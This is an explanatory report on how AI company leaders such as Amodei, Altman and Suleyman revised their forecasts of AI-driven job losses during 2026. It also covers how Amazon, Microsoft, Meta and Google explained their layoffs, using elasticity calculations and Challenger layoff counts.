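On 5 May 2026 Amodei sat beside Jamie Dimon, head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, at an Anthropic briefing on financial services in New York. Amodei said that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, "everyone does the 10% of the job", which then expands to fill the working day and makes people about ten times as productive. He linked this to the Jevons paradox. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient, because people found new uses for the cheaper power. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, presented Amodei's argument as a very different framework from his earlier warnings.

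Amodei had used the 10 per cent argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* in 2024, seven months before he warned about entry-level jobs. His other remark that day, that companies can do the same with less or do more with the same, restated a distinction from his January 2026 essay. His emphasis had changed, however. In January he had thought a recovery like those that followed earlier technologies unlikely, and now he led with the case for one. He still warned that AI was moving faster than any of those technologies and might cause "this big disruption".

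Altman conceded more on 26 May, when he spoke by video link to a Sydney conference run by the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. He said OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology but "pretty wrong on the social and economic implications" (Commonwealth Bank, *We try to think out loud*, 2026). He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs "by now" and was "delighted to be wrong". He added that his intuitions "were just off" (Carrier Management, 2026). Reuters reported him as saying that AI would not bring a global "jobs apocalypse" (The Star, *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'*, 2026).

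He also gave a personal reason. He had tried letting AI answer his emails and Slack messages, but went back to writing them himself because people care about dealing with other people. He said this had changed his view of AI's effect on jobs overall. His experience is weak evidence about junior analysts, whose employers may not care who wrote the spreadsheet. In the same talk he said that the economy was "still very early" in adopting AI, and he acknowledged that what he had warned of might still happen. If adoption has barely begun, a calm job market is a poor guide to what will happen once it is well advanced.

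In the same week, Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, told a Vatican conference there was a "real possibility" that AI would displace human labour on a very large scale, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026).

Suleyman explained his February forecast on 8 June, in a podcast from *The Verge*. "I said 'tasks'," he said, and tasks are only the components of a job. His February sentence did refer to tasks, but his explanation doesn't change the deadline. If AI does take over most of a lawyer's tasks by August 2027, the lawyer will keep a full-time job only if the remaining tasks grow.

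Two days later, Amodei published the fullest explanation of his warnings in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that he had spoken about job losses to give policymakers and companies the best chance to adapt, not to be a "prophet of doom". He called lasting displacement undesirable and dangerous. He wrote that Anthropic tries to help customers find new sources of revenue for their existing staff, but he saw a "decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss despite all such efforts. The cause, he wrote, might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", because AI imitates human thinking so broadly. In a footnote he added that the pace of AI might overwhelm the Jevons paradox, which he had invoked in front of Dimon 36 days earlier.

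Amodei asked for wage insurance, which pays displaced workers part of the difference when they take a lower-paid job, and for tax breaks for firms that keep their staff. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, he wanted long-term income support, paid for by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. An accompanying policy paper from Anthropic (2026) groups the responses by unemployment rate. At about 10 per cent, the bottom of the range in Amodei's 2025 forecast, the company would support rules that slow firms' replacement of workers.

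Altman kept up the lighter tone. In July he told the podcast *Relentless* that he did not expect AI to shorten the working week and that people would be "much busier" than they had imagined (Tangermann, 2026, *Sam Altman Says Even the Power of AI Will Never Lead to*). In August he told the podcaster David Senra that the industry had talked for years about extinction and vanishing jobs without explaining the benefits. He mocked its pitch as "dear peasants, we will bequeath upon you these gifts" and predicted a boom in small businesses (Free Press Journal, *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits*). *Sam Altman Says Gen Z Are Lame for Not Worshipping AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by the end of October he was calling AI's disruption of the job market a good thing and criticising young jobseekers who had not embraced the technology.

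Amodei, by contrast, told CBS News in September that AI's exponential growth was a "warning sign that we need to slow down" (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning*). In early December, after Anthropic's shares had begun trading, he said that risks to employment might limit how fast the United States deploys AI, though he opposed a pause by American companies alone (EconoTimes, *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace*).

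### Does the last tenth of a job expand?

Amodei tied his tenfold figure to Amdahl's law, a rule in computer science that the slowest part of a system limits the speed of the whole. If AI does a share *s* of a job instantly, a worker who spends the whole day on the rest gets through 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) times as much work. Automating half the job doubles output per worker, and automating 90 per cent multiplies it by ten.

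Call that multiple N. If labour is the only cost and firms pass the whole saving on, the price falls to 1/N of its old level, and the employment formula from the first section becomes

share of jobs remaining = N^(e−1)

where *e* is again the price elasticity of demand.

| Share of job automated | Output per worker | Jobs left if price and sales stay the same | Jobs left, e = 0.5 | Jobs left, e = 1 | Jobs left, e = 1.5 |
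|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2 times | 50 per cent | 71 per cent | 100 per cent | 141 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 10 times | 10 per cent | 32 per cent | 100 per cent | 316 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 100 times | 1 per cent | 10 per cent | 100 per cent | 1,000 per cent |

So "everyone" does the last tenth only if the elasticity *e* is at least 1, meaning that customers buy at least ten times as much. With an elasticity of 0.5, about 32 per cent of the jobs remain. The gap between the good and bad outcomes widens as AI takes over more of the job.

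It is also optimistic to assume that elasticity stays constant over so large a price cut. The cotton mills Bessen studied hired for decades, then shed workers once households had enough cloth, and the fall in price that Amodei has in mind would take many services through both stages at once. Businesses might want ten times as much software, but they seem unlikely to want ten times as many audits. Costs other than wages further raise the elasticity needed to preserve jobs. If wages are half the cost, a tenfold rise in productivity lowers the price by only 45 per cent, and keeping every job would require an elasticity of about 3.9.

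The formula counts jobs regardless of who holds them. Junior staff tend to do the work that AI takes over first, such as the document review done by first-year lawyers in Lichtenberg's example. A law firm could win enough new business to keep its headcount and still stop hiring graduates, the people Amodei's original forecast was about.

Amodei doesn't seem to think that the last tenth will stay human for long. Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic CEO：AI会让你效率翻倍，但总会取代你的工作* ("AI will double your efficiency, but will eventually take your job") summarised his view that AI first multiplies what junior office workers produce, then replaces them as automation approaches 100 per cent. At 100 per cent there is no human share left to expand, so no elasticity can save the job. On this account, his hopeful remarks in May and his gloomy essay in June are consistent because they describe earlier and later stages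 of one process, though someone who heard only the May remarks would have missed the less comfortable later stage.

### Why the message changed

David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the *Wall Street Journal* in July that the executives may have noticed that the labour market was not changing as fast as they had expected. Or, he said, they may have realised that it was "simply bad business" to announce that a great new product would destroy the economy, according to PYMNTS's *Tech CEOs Walk Back Dire AI Job Loss Predictions*. Other observers point to the approaching stock market listings and growing public hostility.

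Altman's own explanation concerns the labour market, and the figures partly support it. American unemployment was 4.2 per cent in June 2026. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market and did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. But he found softer hiring of young people in the occupations most exposed to AI, which is where Amodei had said the damage would start. The period Amodei named had only just begun when the mood changed. A calm first year is evidence against the fastest version of his forecast, but it is little guide to what will happen by 2030.

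Chief executives whose companies don't sell AI also changed their minds, and sooner. The consultancy EY-Parthenon found that about 46 per cent of chief executives in January 2025 expected AI to lead to large job cuts, compared with 20 per cent in May 2026. Tech Brew puts the figure at 24 per cent in December 2025, so most of the fall came in 2025, months before Altman or Amodei softened their forecasts and while Amodei was still giving his starkest interviews. Tech Brew also reports that executives in many industries now find AI less effective than they had expected and are still working out how to use it. This is the best evidence that experience, and not only public relations, changed opinion in business.

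The softer forecasts came as both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares, each at an estimated value of $1 trillion, as Rogelberg noted. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) dates Anthropic's draft filing to 1 June, less than four weeks after Amodei's appearance with Dimon. But nine days after the filing Amodei published his essay on lasting job loss, and he called for a slowdown in September, so if the planned sale softened his tone, the effect was brief. Suleyman also softened his forecasts in those weeks, although Microsoft has been a listed company for decades. It is also unclear whether a share sale would encourage or discourage forecasts of job loss. A forecast that AI will replace office workers alarms voters, but investors may take it to mean that AI companies could collect part of those workers' pay.

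The case for public hostility is stronger, at least for OpenAI. Gizmodo cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which more than half of Americans worried that AI would put someone in their household out of work, and an NBC poll in which 26 per cent viewed AI positively and nearly twice as many negatively. Technology founders are also much keener on speed than the public. In a poll by Stanford and Berkeley researchers, 77 per cent of founders thought the United States should accelerate AI as fast as possible, against about 30 per cent of Democrats and half of Republicans, according to 凤凰网科技's *美国科技巨头态度突变* (2026), a Chinese report on the *Wall Street Journal* article. Graduates booed mentions of AI at commencement speeches in 2026, and residents fought data centres across the country.

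OpenAI's executives have said they were responding to this mood. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said in 2025 that it was important to "really be straight up" about which groups AI might displace. A year later he told the *San Francisco Standard* that some of the talk was "not necessarily responsible" and that OpenAI had to do a much better job of explaining why AI would be good for families. Altman's complaint to Senra was also about messaging, and neither man reported a new finding about employment. Amodei rejected this approach in his June essay, writing that people worry because they correctly see that the risks are real, not because AI needs "better marketing".

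Anthropic's revenue is evidence against Autor's second explanation, that predicting doom is bad for sales. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from about $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to Channelchek's *Anthropic Files for IPO as Revenue Surges to $16.3 Billion*. During that year, its chief executive was the industry's best-known forecaster of job losses. His warnings may have driven away some customers, but plainly not many. Bad publicity is a more serious threat to a company such as OpenAI, which sells subscriptions to the public as well as to businesses.

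The labour data and public hostility are both well-supported explanations for Altman's shift, and he has cited each himself. Amodei's shift looks more like the ordinary habit of adjusting emphasis to the audience. He emphasised the argument that AI expands work to bankers, who buy Anthropic's products, and the argument that it causes lasting job losses to policymakers, though he mentioned the opposite possibility to both.

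### Notice or advertisement

The softer tone has made critics more suspicious of the earlier warnings. Some had already called Amodei's predictions "doom marketing". Such forecasts also advertise a powerful product, and may make managers fear that competitors are about to use it to cut costs. Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who argues that an executive who says everyone will use AI for everything is trying to make listeners act so that it comes true. Suleyman's 18-month deadline is the most open to this criticism, since he builds the models that would do the automating and gave the forecast to a newspaper that business customers read.

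The other reading is that the executives sincerely believed in the danger they warned about. Altman talked about AI destroying jobs years before he had a product to promote. People outside the companies hold similar views. In a Carnegie Endowment paper, Tawil places the economist Anton Korinek among "the alarmed", alongside Altman, Amodei and Suleyman. Anthropic's head of economics also publicly contradicted his chief executive's timetable, which would be odd for the company to allow if it were using that timetable as advertising.

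Amodei's calls for taxes, and Anthropic's for limits on replacing workers, are again the best evidence of sincerity, though both measures would also cost competitors money. Anthropic insists in its policy paper that any such limits apply to every firm, because a firm that slows down alone loses its market to the others. In December, Amodei objected to a pause by American companies alone for similar reasons. He has offered to accept a burden that his rivals would share, which is more than most of his peers have offered. Until a government acts, Anthropic remains free to sell to firms that want fewer staff.

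## How Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google explained their job cuts

Altman and Amodei were mostly predicting what would happen to other companies' employees, but Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google have had to explain cuts to their own staff. They often did so only months after a senior executive made a striking claim about AI's effect on office work.

An executive who denies that AI caused a layoff usually means that software has not taken over the work. The company may still have cut the jobs to free money for data centres, or reorganised because AI is changing what its customers buy. Senior people at Amazon and Microsoft have acknowledged such indirect effects while denying that AI took over the work.

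### Amazon

On 17 June 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, sent employees a memo about generative AI, which the company also published on its blog. He expected AI to "reduce our total corporate workforce" over the next few years, GeekWire reported. He wrote that Amazon would need fewer people in some jobs and more in others, and that it was hard to know "exactly where this nets out over time". He did not say how many jobs would go. Corporate (office) staff made up about 350,000 of Amazon's 1.5 million employees, according to Entrepreneur's *Amazon CEO Reveals the Real Reason Behind the Company’s 14,000 Job Cuts*.

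Four months later, on 28 October, Amazon told staff that it would cut about 14,000 corporate roles, or 4 per cent of the total. In the message, Beth Galetti, who runs human resources, presented the cuts as a continuation of the campaign against bureaucracy that Jassy had started the year before. She said that Amazon was removing layers of management and moving resources to its "biggest bets". Most of those affected would have 90 days to look for another job inside the company.

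Galetti expected staff to ask why a company that was doing well would cut jobs. She answered that AI was the most transformative technology since the internet and was letting companies innovate much faster. She wrote that Amazon had to be "organized more leanly" to keep up, but not that AI was doing anybody's job.

Two days later, an analyst asked Jassy about headcount on the quarterly earnings call. Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025) quotes his reply that the cuts were not really financially driven and "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least". He said the reason was culture, because Amazon had grown so fast for several years that it had ended up with many more people and layers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon’s 14,000 layoffs weren’t about cutting costs*, took him to mean that the motive was "not at all financial". That is firmer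 than what he said, since he qualified both denials with "really" and limited the one about AI to "right now".

Jassy's June forecast is compatible with his October denial, because the forecast covered the next few years and only four months had passed. But Galetti's message makes it harder to separate the forecast from the cuts. She wrote that in 2026 Amazon expected, "as Andy talked about earlier this year", to keep hiring in some areas while finding more places to remove layers and "realize efficiency gains". Jassy's June memo had used "efficiency gains" to describe what Amazon would get from AI. Employees who remembered the memo had good reason to connect it with the cuts, but two days after Galetti's message Jassy told analysts there was no connection yet.

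The culture explanation does have a history. In September 2024, nine months before his memo on AI, Jassy asked each part of the company to raise its ratio of ordinary staff to managers by at least 15 per cent. But a target of that size accounts for only a small part of the cuts that followed. If Amazon's 350,000 corporate employees included one manager for every eight other workers, raising the ratio from 8 to 9.2 would remove about 5,100 of roughly 38,900 managers. If the ratio began at five, the same 15 per cent increase would remove about 7,600. By the end of January 2026 Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs, and many of those people were not managers. CNBC reviewed the notices Amazon filed in four states after the October round and found that nearly 40 per cent of the listed jobs were in engineering.

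Removing management layers can't be the only reason for the cuts, though Amazon may have gone well past 15 per cent. Engineers also lose their jobs when a company closes a project, and over-hiring may have contributed. Axios noted that technology companies were still working off the hiring binges that followed the pandemic, and Jassy's own remark about growth also suggests over-hiring.

On 28 January 2026, Amazon (2026) announced a second round of about 16,000 cuts. Galetti again said the aim was fewer layers, more ownership and less bureaucracy, and explained that some teams had not finished their reorganisation in October. She did not mention AI this time, though she said the world was "changing faster than ever". She also anticipated staff asking whether Amazon would now announce broad reductions every few months, and answered, "That's not our plan."

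Amazon has kept to the literal wording of that, and its later rounds in 2026 were small. In October it cut fewer than 1,000 white-collar jobs in the United States, India and Britain, mainly in the division that runs its shopping site, according to *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division* (Sinkewicz, 2026). On 1 December it cut hundreds more. This round was also fewer than 1,000 and coincided with the annual conference where AWS presents its new products, according to *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units* (Betz, 2026). A spokesperson described it as a "relatively small number of roles" in KIRO 7's *Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees* (2026).

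Grace L. (2026) reported in *Amazon Layoffs Hit Hundreds as Company Says AI Isn't to Blame* that Amazon again denied AI was behind the December cuts. Outsiders have little evidence to test this claim. Software can take over a lot of routine work in human resources, but a company might trim old businesses such as Kindle and books for many reasons, and a few hundred job cuts across four units show no clear pattern.

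It is also hard to tell how many corporate jobs Amazon has refilled since the cuts, because its quarterly reports give only total headcount. That total nearly doubled from 798,000 in 2019 to 1.5 million in June 2025, and most of those employees work in warehouses. The 30,000 cuts were nearly 9 per cent of corporate staff but only 2 per cent of all employees, so an ordinary year of warehouse hiring could hide them.

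### The robots in Amazon's warehouses

Amazon's plans for warehouse work appeared in internal strategy papers from its robotics team, which *The New York Times* described on 21 October 2025, a week before the first round of corporate cuts. The team aimed to automate 75 per cent of Amazon's operations. It expected robots to let the company avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027, which would save about 30 cents on each item that Amazon picked, packed and delivered. Executives had told the board that they hoped to sell twice as many products by 2033 without adding to the American workforce. Amazon would otherwise have needed to hire more than 600,000 people.

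These figures count workers Amazon would avoid hiring. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon employees face layoffs as company frees up cash for AI spending*, writing about the January cuts, mentioned efforts to "replace over half a million jobs with robots", and many readers will have taken this to mean half a million dismissals. In the first section's calculation, sales and output per worker both double, so the number of jobs stays the same. Amazon could carry out the whole plan without laying off one warehouse worker, and could truthfully say so. The plan would hurt people who would have applied for those jobs, and towns that expected a new warehouse to employ as many people as the old ones.

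According to the *Times*, the papers also included ideas for wording, such as using "advanced technology" instead of "automation" and "AI" when discussing robotics, and "cobot", a word for a robot that works alongside a person, instead of "robot". They also covered building Amazon's image as a good corporate citizen through community events such as parades.

Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and reflected one team's view, not its overall hiring strategy. It denied telling executives to avoid particular terms and said its community work was unrelated to automation. It also said it planned to fill 250,000 jobs for the coming holiday season.

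Amazon's reply about the status of the papers is reasonable, because large companies make many plans that they never carry out, and a robotics team has every reason to promise its board large savings. Its point about holiday jobs is weaker, because seasonal hiring in one winter has no bearing on a plan that runs to 2033. The papers show that somebody at Amazon thought the plain terms would be badly received and proposed softer ones. They do not show that the company adopted the softer terms, and its chief executive had used the plain ones in a memo he published four months earlier.

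### Microsoft in 2025

Microsoft cut about 15,000 jobs in 2025, 6,000 in May and 9,000 in July. In April, Nadella had said that AI was writing perhaps 20 to 30 per cent of the code in some of the company's projects. The July round was Microsoft's largest in more than two years, according to Fortune (2025). It affected the Xbox video-game business, among others. The head of Xbox told his staff that he was removing layers of management.

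A week later, on 9 July, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Touts $500 Million AI Savings While Slashing Jobs* (2025) reported that Judson Althoff, then Microsoft's chief commercial officer, had told employees that AI saved the company more than $500 million in its call centres in the previous year. He said it had also made staff and customers more satisfied and was raising productivity in sales and software engineering.

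The $500 million figure comes from one unnamed person who knew of the presentation, and nobody outside Microsoft knows how the company calculated it. If a call-centre worker cost $50,000 a year, that sum would pay for 10,000 of them. But Microsoft could have saved the money in other ways, such as by answering more calls with the same staff. Firms also often hire contractors to run their call centres, so any lost jobs might not appear in Microsoft's headcount.

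Also on 9 July, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, launched a $4 billion programme to teach people to use AI, and reporters' first question was about the layoffs. He said efficiency gains from AI were "not a predominant factor", GeekWire reported, and pointed to changing markets and the need to move money towards growth. In a later interview he acknowledged that rising capital spending, an estimated $80 billion in the year just ended, had created pressure to hold down operating costs, and that operating costs in the technology industry are "more about the number of employees than anything else".

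Smith and Althoff were answering different questions, so both may have been right. Half a billion dollars is a large sum for a call-centre budget but less than 1 per cent of what Microsoft was spending on data centres and other long-lived assets. By Smith's account, AI put pressure on the staff budget because it was expensive, long before it was good enough to do the work. Smith was also asked what he would say to longtime employees who had lost their jobs and then seen the company commit billions to training other people. He defended both decisions as investment in the future and added, "It doesn't mean that anyone should feel better."

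In a memo to all employees on 24 July, published as *Recommitting to our why, what, and how* (2025), Nadella admitted to an "incongruence". He wrote that Microsoft was thriving by every measure and investing more than ever, and that its headcount was "relatively unchanged", yet it had laid people off. He called this "the enigma of success in an industry that has no franchise value", by which he seems to have meant that past success protects nobody in technology. He said that to empower people in the age of AI, Microsoft should build tools with which they could make their own tools. He imagined eight billion people each able to summon a researcher, an analyst or a coding agent.

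In the memo, Nadella doesn't directly say why those 15,000 people had to go. He mentions new business models and a new "production function", an economist's term for how a firm turns labour and equipment into output. Changing it can mean using more equipment and fewer people, though he doesn't spell that out. Smith had already told a reporter more plainly that spending on equipment made it harder to pay for people.

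The claim about headcount was correct. Microsoft had about 228,000 employees in both June 2024 and June 2025, so it must have hired about as many people as left. But the second count was on 30 June 2025, two days before the July notices went out, so the 9,000 cuts show up only in the June 2026 figure of 223,000. Because headcount fell by only 5,000, Microsoft must have hired at least about 4,000 people during that year, even if nobody resigned or retired.

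### Microsoft in 2026

On 23 April 2026 Microsoft offered voluntary retirement to about 7 per cent of its American employees, based on their combined age and years of service. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Offers Buyouts to About 7% of US Workers* (2026) calculated that about 8,750 people qualified and reported that the company had never done buyouts on this scale. One specialist told Fortune (2026) that buyouts spare loyal workers the blow of being laid off, and employers from having to assess each person's skills and performance carefully enough to withstand a lawsuit. She thought buyouts were spreading because AI and financial pressure had led companies to decide they needed fewer people.

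More than 30 per cent of those eligible accepted. On 6 July Microsoft cut about 4,800 further roles, or 2.1 per cent of its workforce, mostly in its commercial business and Xbox. In *The latest in our company transformation*, Amy Coleman, the chief people officer, told staff that the work had to change because customers' needs and the business models that served them were changing. She said the company had moved more than 4,000 people into new roles over the past year and that four game studios would pass to new management.

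Coleman also told staff that the roles were "not being replaced by AI". She said AI could now automate some of their daily tasks, and warned that other parts of the business would need similar changes.

Coleman's denial is plausible for Xbox, since handing over whole studios looks like a retreat from part of the games business. It is less clearly plausible for the commercial cuts, which Coleman linked to the Frontier Company, a new division that places Microsoft's engineers inside customers' firms to help them adopt AI. If customers now want engineers instead of salespeople, AI has changed which jobs Microsoft needs, even if it does none of the old ones. Suleyman had also forecast that AI would automate most computer-based tasks within 12 to 18 months, so staff could reasonably wonder how long Coleman's denial would remain true.

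The largest offer came on 26 October, when Microsoft invited about 60,000 people in the United States, Canada, India and Britain, 27 per cent of its workforce, to consider leaving with financial support. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Confirms About 60,000 Employees Eligible For Voluntary Exit Offer*, noted that Coleman's post did not mention AI this time. Coleman presented the offer as a way for employees "to shape their next chapter".

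*Microsoft's 60,000-person buyout offer hints at a future with fewer workers* (John, 2026) reports a company spokesperson's forecast that under 5 per cent, or fewer than 3,000 people, would accept, because similar programmes elsewhere attract 3 to 5 per cent. Millward calculated that 18,000 would leave if the offer proved as popular as the spring retirement programme, but that programme is a poor guide because it was offered to people with long service, on more generous terms. Microsoft's finance chief also told staff to expect "very few" departures, citing opportunities for growth at the company.

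The choice of teams that received the offer is more informative than Microsoft's official explanation. According to the accounts that John collected, the offer covered finance, human resources, Xbox, Windows and devices, and also the groups that build Copilot and other AI products. It excluded security teams, some data-centre staff and the commercial business, which sells to companies. Microsoft was therefore willing to lose some of the people who make its AI products, which doesn't fit a simple account in which AI teams grow and all others shrink.

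Joseph Phillips, an economist at Seattle University, told John that he did not see the offer as a plan for major downsizing. Microsoft had about 144,000 employees in 2019, before the pandemic, and even after the cuts it has over 50 per cent more. "They have been hiring while they have been laying people off," he said. The figures support him up to June 2026, but don't yet include the July cuts or anyone who accepted the October offer.

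### Meta

Meta cut about 8,000 people, roughly a tenth of its staff, in May 2026. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had prepared investors for smaller teams, but not for a cut of that size. In January 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Meta would probably have an AI that year that could work as a mid-level engineer. On the January 2026 earnings call he said that one very talented person could now finish projects that used to need big teams, and that Meta was flattening its organisation.

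Meta had explained smaller rounds of cuts differently. Early in 2025 it dismissed about 5 per cent of its staff as low performers and said that it would refill the posts. That October it cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, saying that smaller groups would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. AI specialists were then among the industry's most expensive employees, so the October cut is hard to explain as a way of saving money on routine work or automating it.

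Meta told staff in a memo that it was making the May 2026 cuts to run more efficiently and to offset its other investments. The second reason is the most direct statement by any of the four companies that it cut jobs to help pay for something else. AI data centres account for most of the growth in Meta's capital expenditure.

In August, less than three months after the cuts, Zuckerberg published his open letter on AI and individual empowerment. He forecast smaller companies but did not mention Meta's cuts, which would have been an early example. Meta's memo does not contradict the letter, because Meta did not claim that AI was now doing the 8,000 jobs. But Zuckerberg's promise is about everyone who will use Meta's AI in the future, rather than the employees in the memo, whose salaries Meta was weighing against the cost of building that AI.

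It is too early to call the reduction permanent. Meta had more than 86,000 employees in autumn 2022 and about 67,000 by the end of 2023, after two large rounds of layoffs. By the end of 2025 it had about 79,000, having regained more than half of the decline. Cutting 8,000 jobs leaves about 71,000, still above its 2023 low.

### Google

Pichai has been the most reassuring about engineers. In October 2024 he told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of new code at Google, and that engineers then reviewed and accepted it. In June 2025 he told a Bloomberg conference that he expected Google to employ more engineers the following year, because AI made each of them more productive and the company wanted to build more. Like Amodei in his hopeful remarks, he was assuming that demand for engineers' work would grow as fast as their productivity.

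Pichai put more emphasis on productivity when he spoke to staff at a company meeting in July 2025. According to CNBC, he said that companies usually respond to heavy investment by adding a lot of people, but that this time Google had to accomplish more through higher productivity. The two statements are compatible, since engineers could have been an exception.

Google has since relied mainly on voluntary exits. In June 2025 it offered them to American staff in search and related teams. The executive in charge wrote that the offer suited people who did not feel aligned with the strategy or had difficulty meeting expectations, and that he hoped the others would stay. *Google expands voluntary exit offers to Europe, Canada and Japan* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing a Reuters story, reports that the company made similar offers in Canada, France, Germany, Japan and Switzerland between June and November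 2026.

Google confirmed the new offers to Reuters, which could not establish how many people had accepted. Kanchwala, in *Tech Layoffs*, writes that the offers appear to exclude Google Cloud and the AI laboratory DeepMind. Gupta (2026), in *Google expands voluntary buyout offers to five countries amid rising AI costs*, describes them as part of an effort to manage expenses as AI spending rises. Google has not given that explanation itself, though it fits what Pichai told his staff in 2025.

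Google's compulsory cuts have been far smaller by comparison. In August 2026 it cut 52 jobs in Washington state, its first significant reduction there since 2023 (Stan, 2026, *Google layoffs hit 52 jobs in Washington state*). The same week, it lost four of its best-known AI researchers, whom it wanted to keep. In November, Google denied reports of mass layoffs at Google Cloud in India and said it had eliminated about 30 roles in a small restructuring (Bhardwaj, 2026, *Google Cloud Layoffs*). It did not make clear whether more cuts would follow.

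Those two rounds affected about 80 people in a company of roughly 190,000. Alphabet had about the same number of employees at the end of 2022, before it cut 12,000 jobs in January 2023. Its headcount fell to about 183,000 and was back to 190,000 by autumn 2025. The figures up to that point are reasonably consistent with Pichai's claim that Google would go on hiring. Later figures depend on how many people took the voluntary offers, which Google has not disclosed.

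### The four companies side by side

The headcounts in the table date from before each round unless it gives another date. The reasons are the companies' own.

| Company and date | Size | Reason given to staff | Reason given to investors or the press | Headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, October 2025 and January 2026 | About 30,000 corporate jobs | Fewer layers and less bureaucracy; in October, also the speed that AI demands | Culture; not really money or AI, "not right now" | About 350,000 corporate, 1.5 million in all |
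| Amazon, October and December 2026 | Fewer than 1,000 each time | – | In December, a small number of roles and not because of AI | – |
| Microsoft, May and July 2025 | About 15,000 jobs | A changing industry; fewer layers at Xbox | Shifting priorities; pressure from capital spending; AI "not a predominant factor" | 228,000 in both June 2024 and June 2025 |
| Microsoft, April to July 2026 | Over 30 per cent of about 8,750 people offered retirement; about 4,800 jobs cut | Changing customers and business models; roles "not being replaced by AI" | The same memo, which Microsoft published | 223,000 in June 2026 |
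| Microsoft, October 2026 | Exit offer to 60,000 people | More choice for those thinking of leaving | "The right talent in the right places"; under 5 per cent expected to accept | 223,000 |
| Meta, May 2026 | About 8,000 jobs | Efficiency; offsetting other investments | Before the cuts, that one person could do the work of big teams | About 79,000 at the end of 2025 |
| Google, June to November 2026 | Exit offers in five countries; about 80 jobs cut | For similar offers in 2025, a way out for people who did not fit the strategy | In November, a small restructuring and no mass layoffs | About 190,000 in autumn 2025 |

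## When AI is named as the cause of a layoff

While Amazon and Microsoft denied that software had taken over their employees' work, other companies announced that it had or soon would. By the end of November 2026, employers in the United States had cited AI in about a fifth of the job cuts they announced that year. That figure reflects only what employers say. Some have reasons to blame AI for cuts it didn't cause, which critics call AI washing, and others have reasons not to mention AI when it is the cause.

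### How a layoff enters the count

Most headlines about AI layoffs rely on Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. Each month it publishes a tally of the job cuts American employers have announced, sorted by the reason the employer gave. It has tracked AI as a separate reason since 2023, and its *Challenger Report* (2026) for June lists AI beside economic conditions, closings, restructuring and loss of contract. Nobody in this process checks what the software can do before the firm records the employer's reason.

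*AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), published by Human Resources Director in October 2026, gave the total only to July, when AI accounted for 24 per cent of announced cuts. By the end of November the total was 142,393, or about 21 per cent, according to the same publication's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). The total for the same months of 2025 was 54,694.

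AI's share of all cuts rose even faster than the number of AI cuts, partly because other cuts fell. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, puts all announced cuts at 692,510 up to November, down 41 per cent from a 2025 total swollen by federal government job cuts. This year's AI cuts would be about 12 per cent of that 2025 total.

The monthly figures, some of which come from subtracting one of Challenger's running totals from the next, swing wildly:

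| Month in 2026 | Cuts citing AI | All announced cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40 per cent |
| June | 14,029 | 45,849 | 31 per cent |
| July | 10,970 | 33,429 | 33 per cent |
| August and September together | 7,423 | 96,162 | 8 per cent |
| October | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3 per cent |
| November | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28 per cent |

A few large announcements can determine a month's total of job cuts attributed to AI. That total fell thirtyfold between May and October and rebounded in November, but AI's ability to do office work did not change in step. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030 and named AI among the reasons. Ohio, where the company has its headquarters, recorded 15,790 cuts that month, against 1,380 a year earlier. Procter & Gamble's plan may therefore account for most of November's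 AI cuts.

Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Challenger's figure from the start of 2023 to October 2026 works out at about 193,000. The two totals are close, but neither confirms the other, because both depend on the reasons employers give for layoffs.

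Such counts can be too high because an employer may falsely name AI as the cause, and announced cuts don't always happen. CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges, cautions that Challenger's report combines cuts planned for the near future with cuts planned for years from now, and also combines dismissals with jobs that are eliminated when people leave.

These counts can also be too low. Lichtenberg points out that Goldman counts only announced layoffs, so it misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink without layoffs. Suppose a company has 1,000 support staff, a fifth of whom leave each year, and it stops replacing them because a chatbot can take the calls. After two years it has 640 left, so AI has removed 360 jobs without any layoffs. Klarna, the Swedish payments company, shrank in much this way. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said in late 2024 that it had stopped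 hiring about a year earlier and had gone from 4,500 people to 3,500 as staff left.

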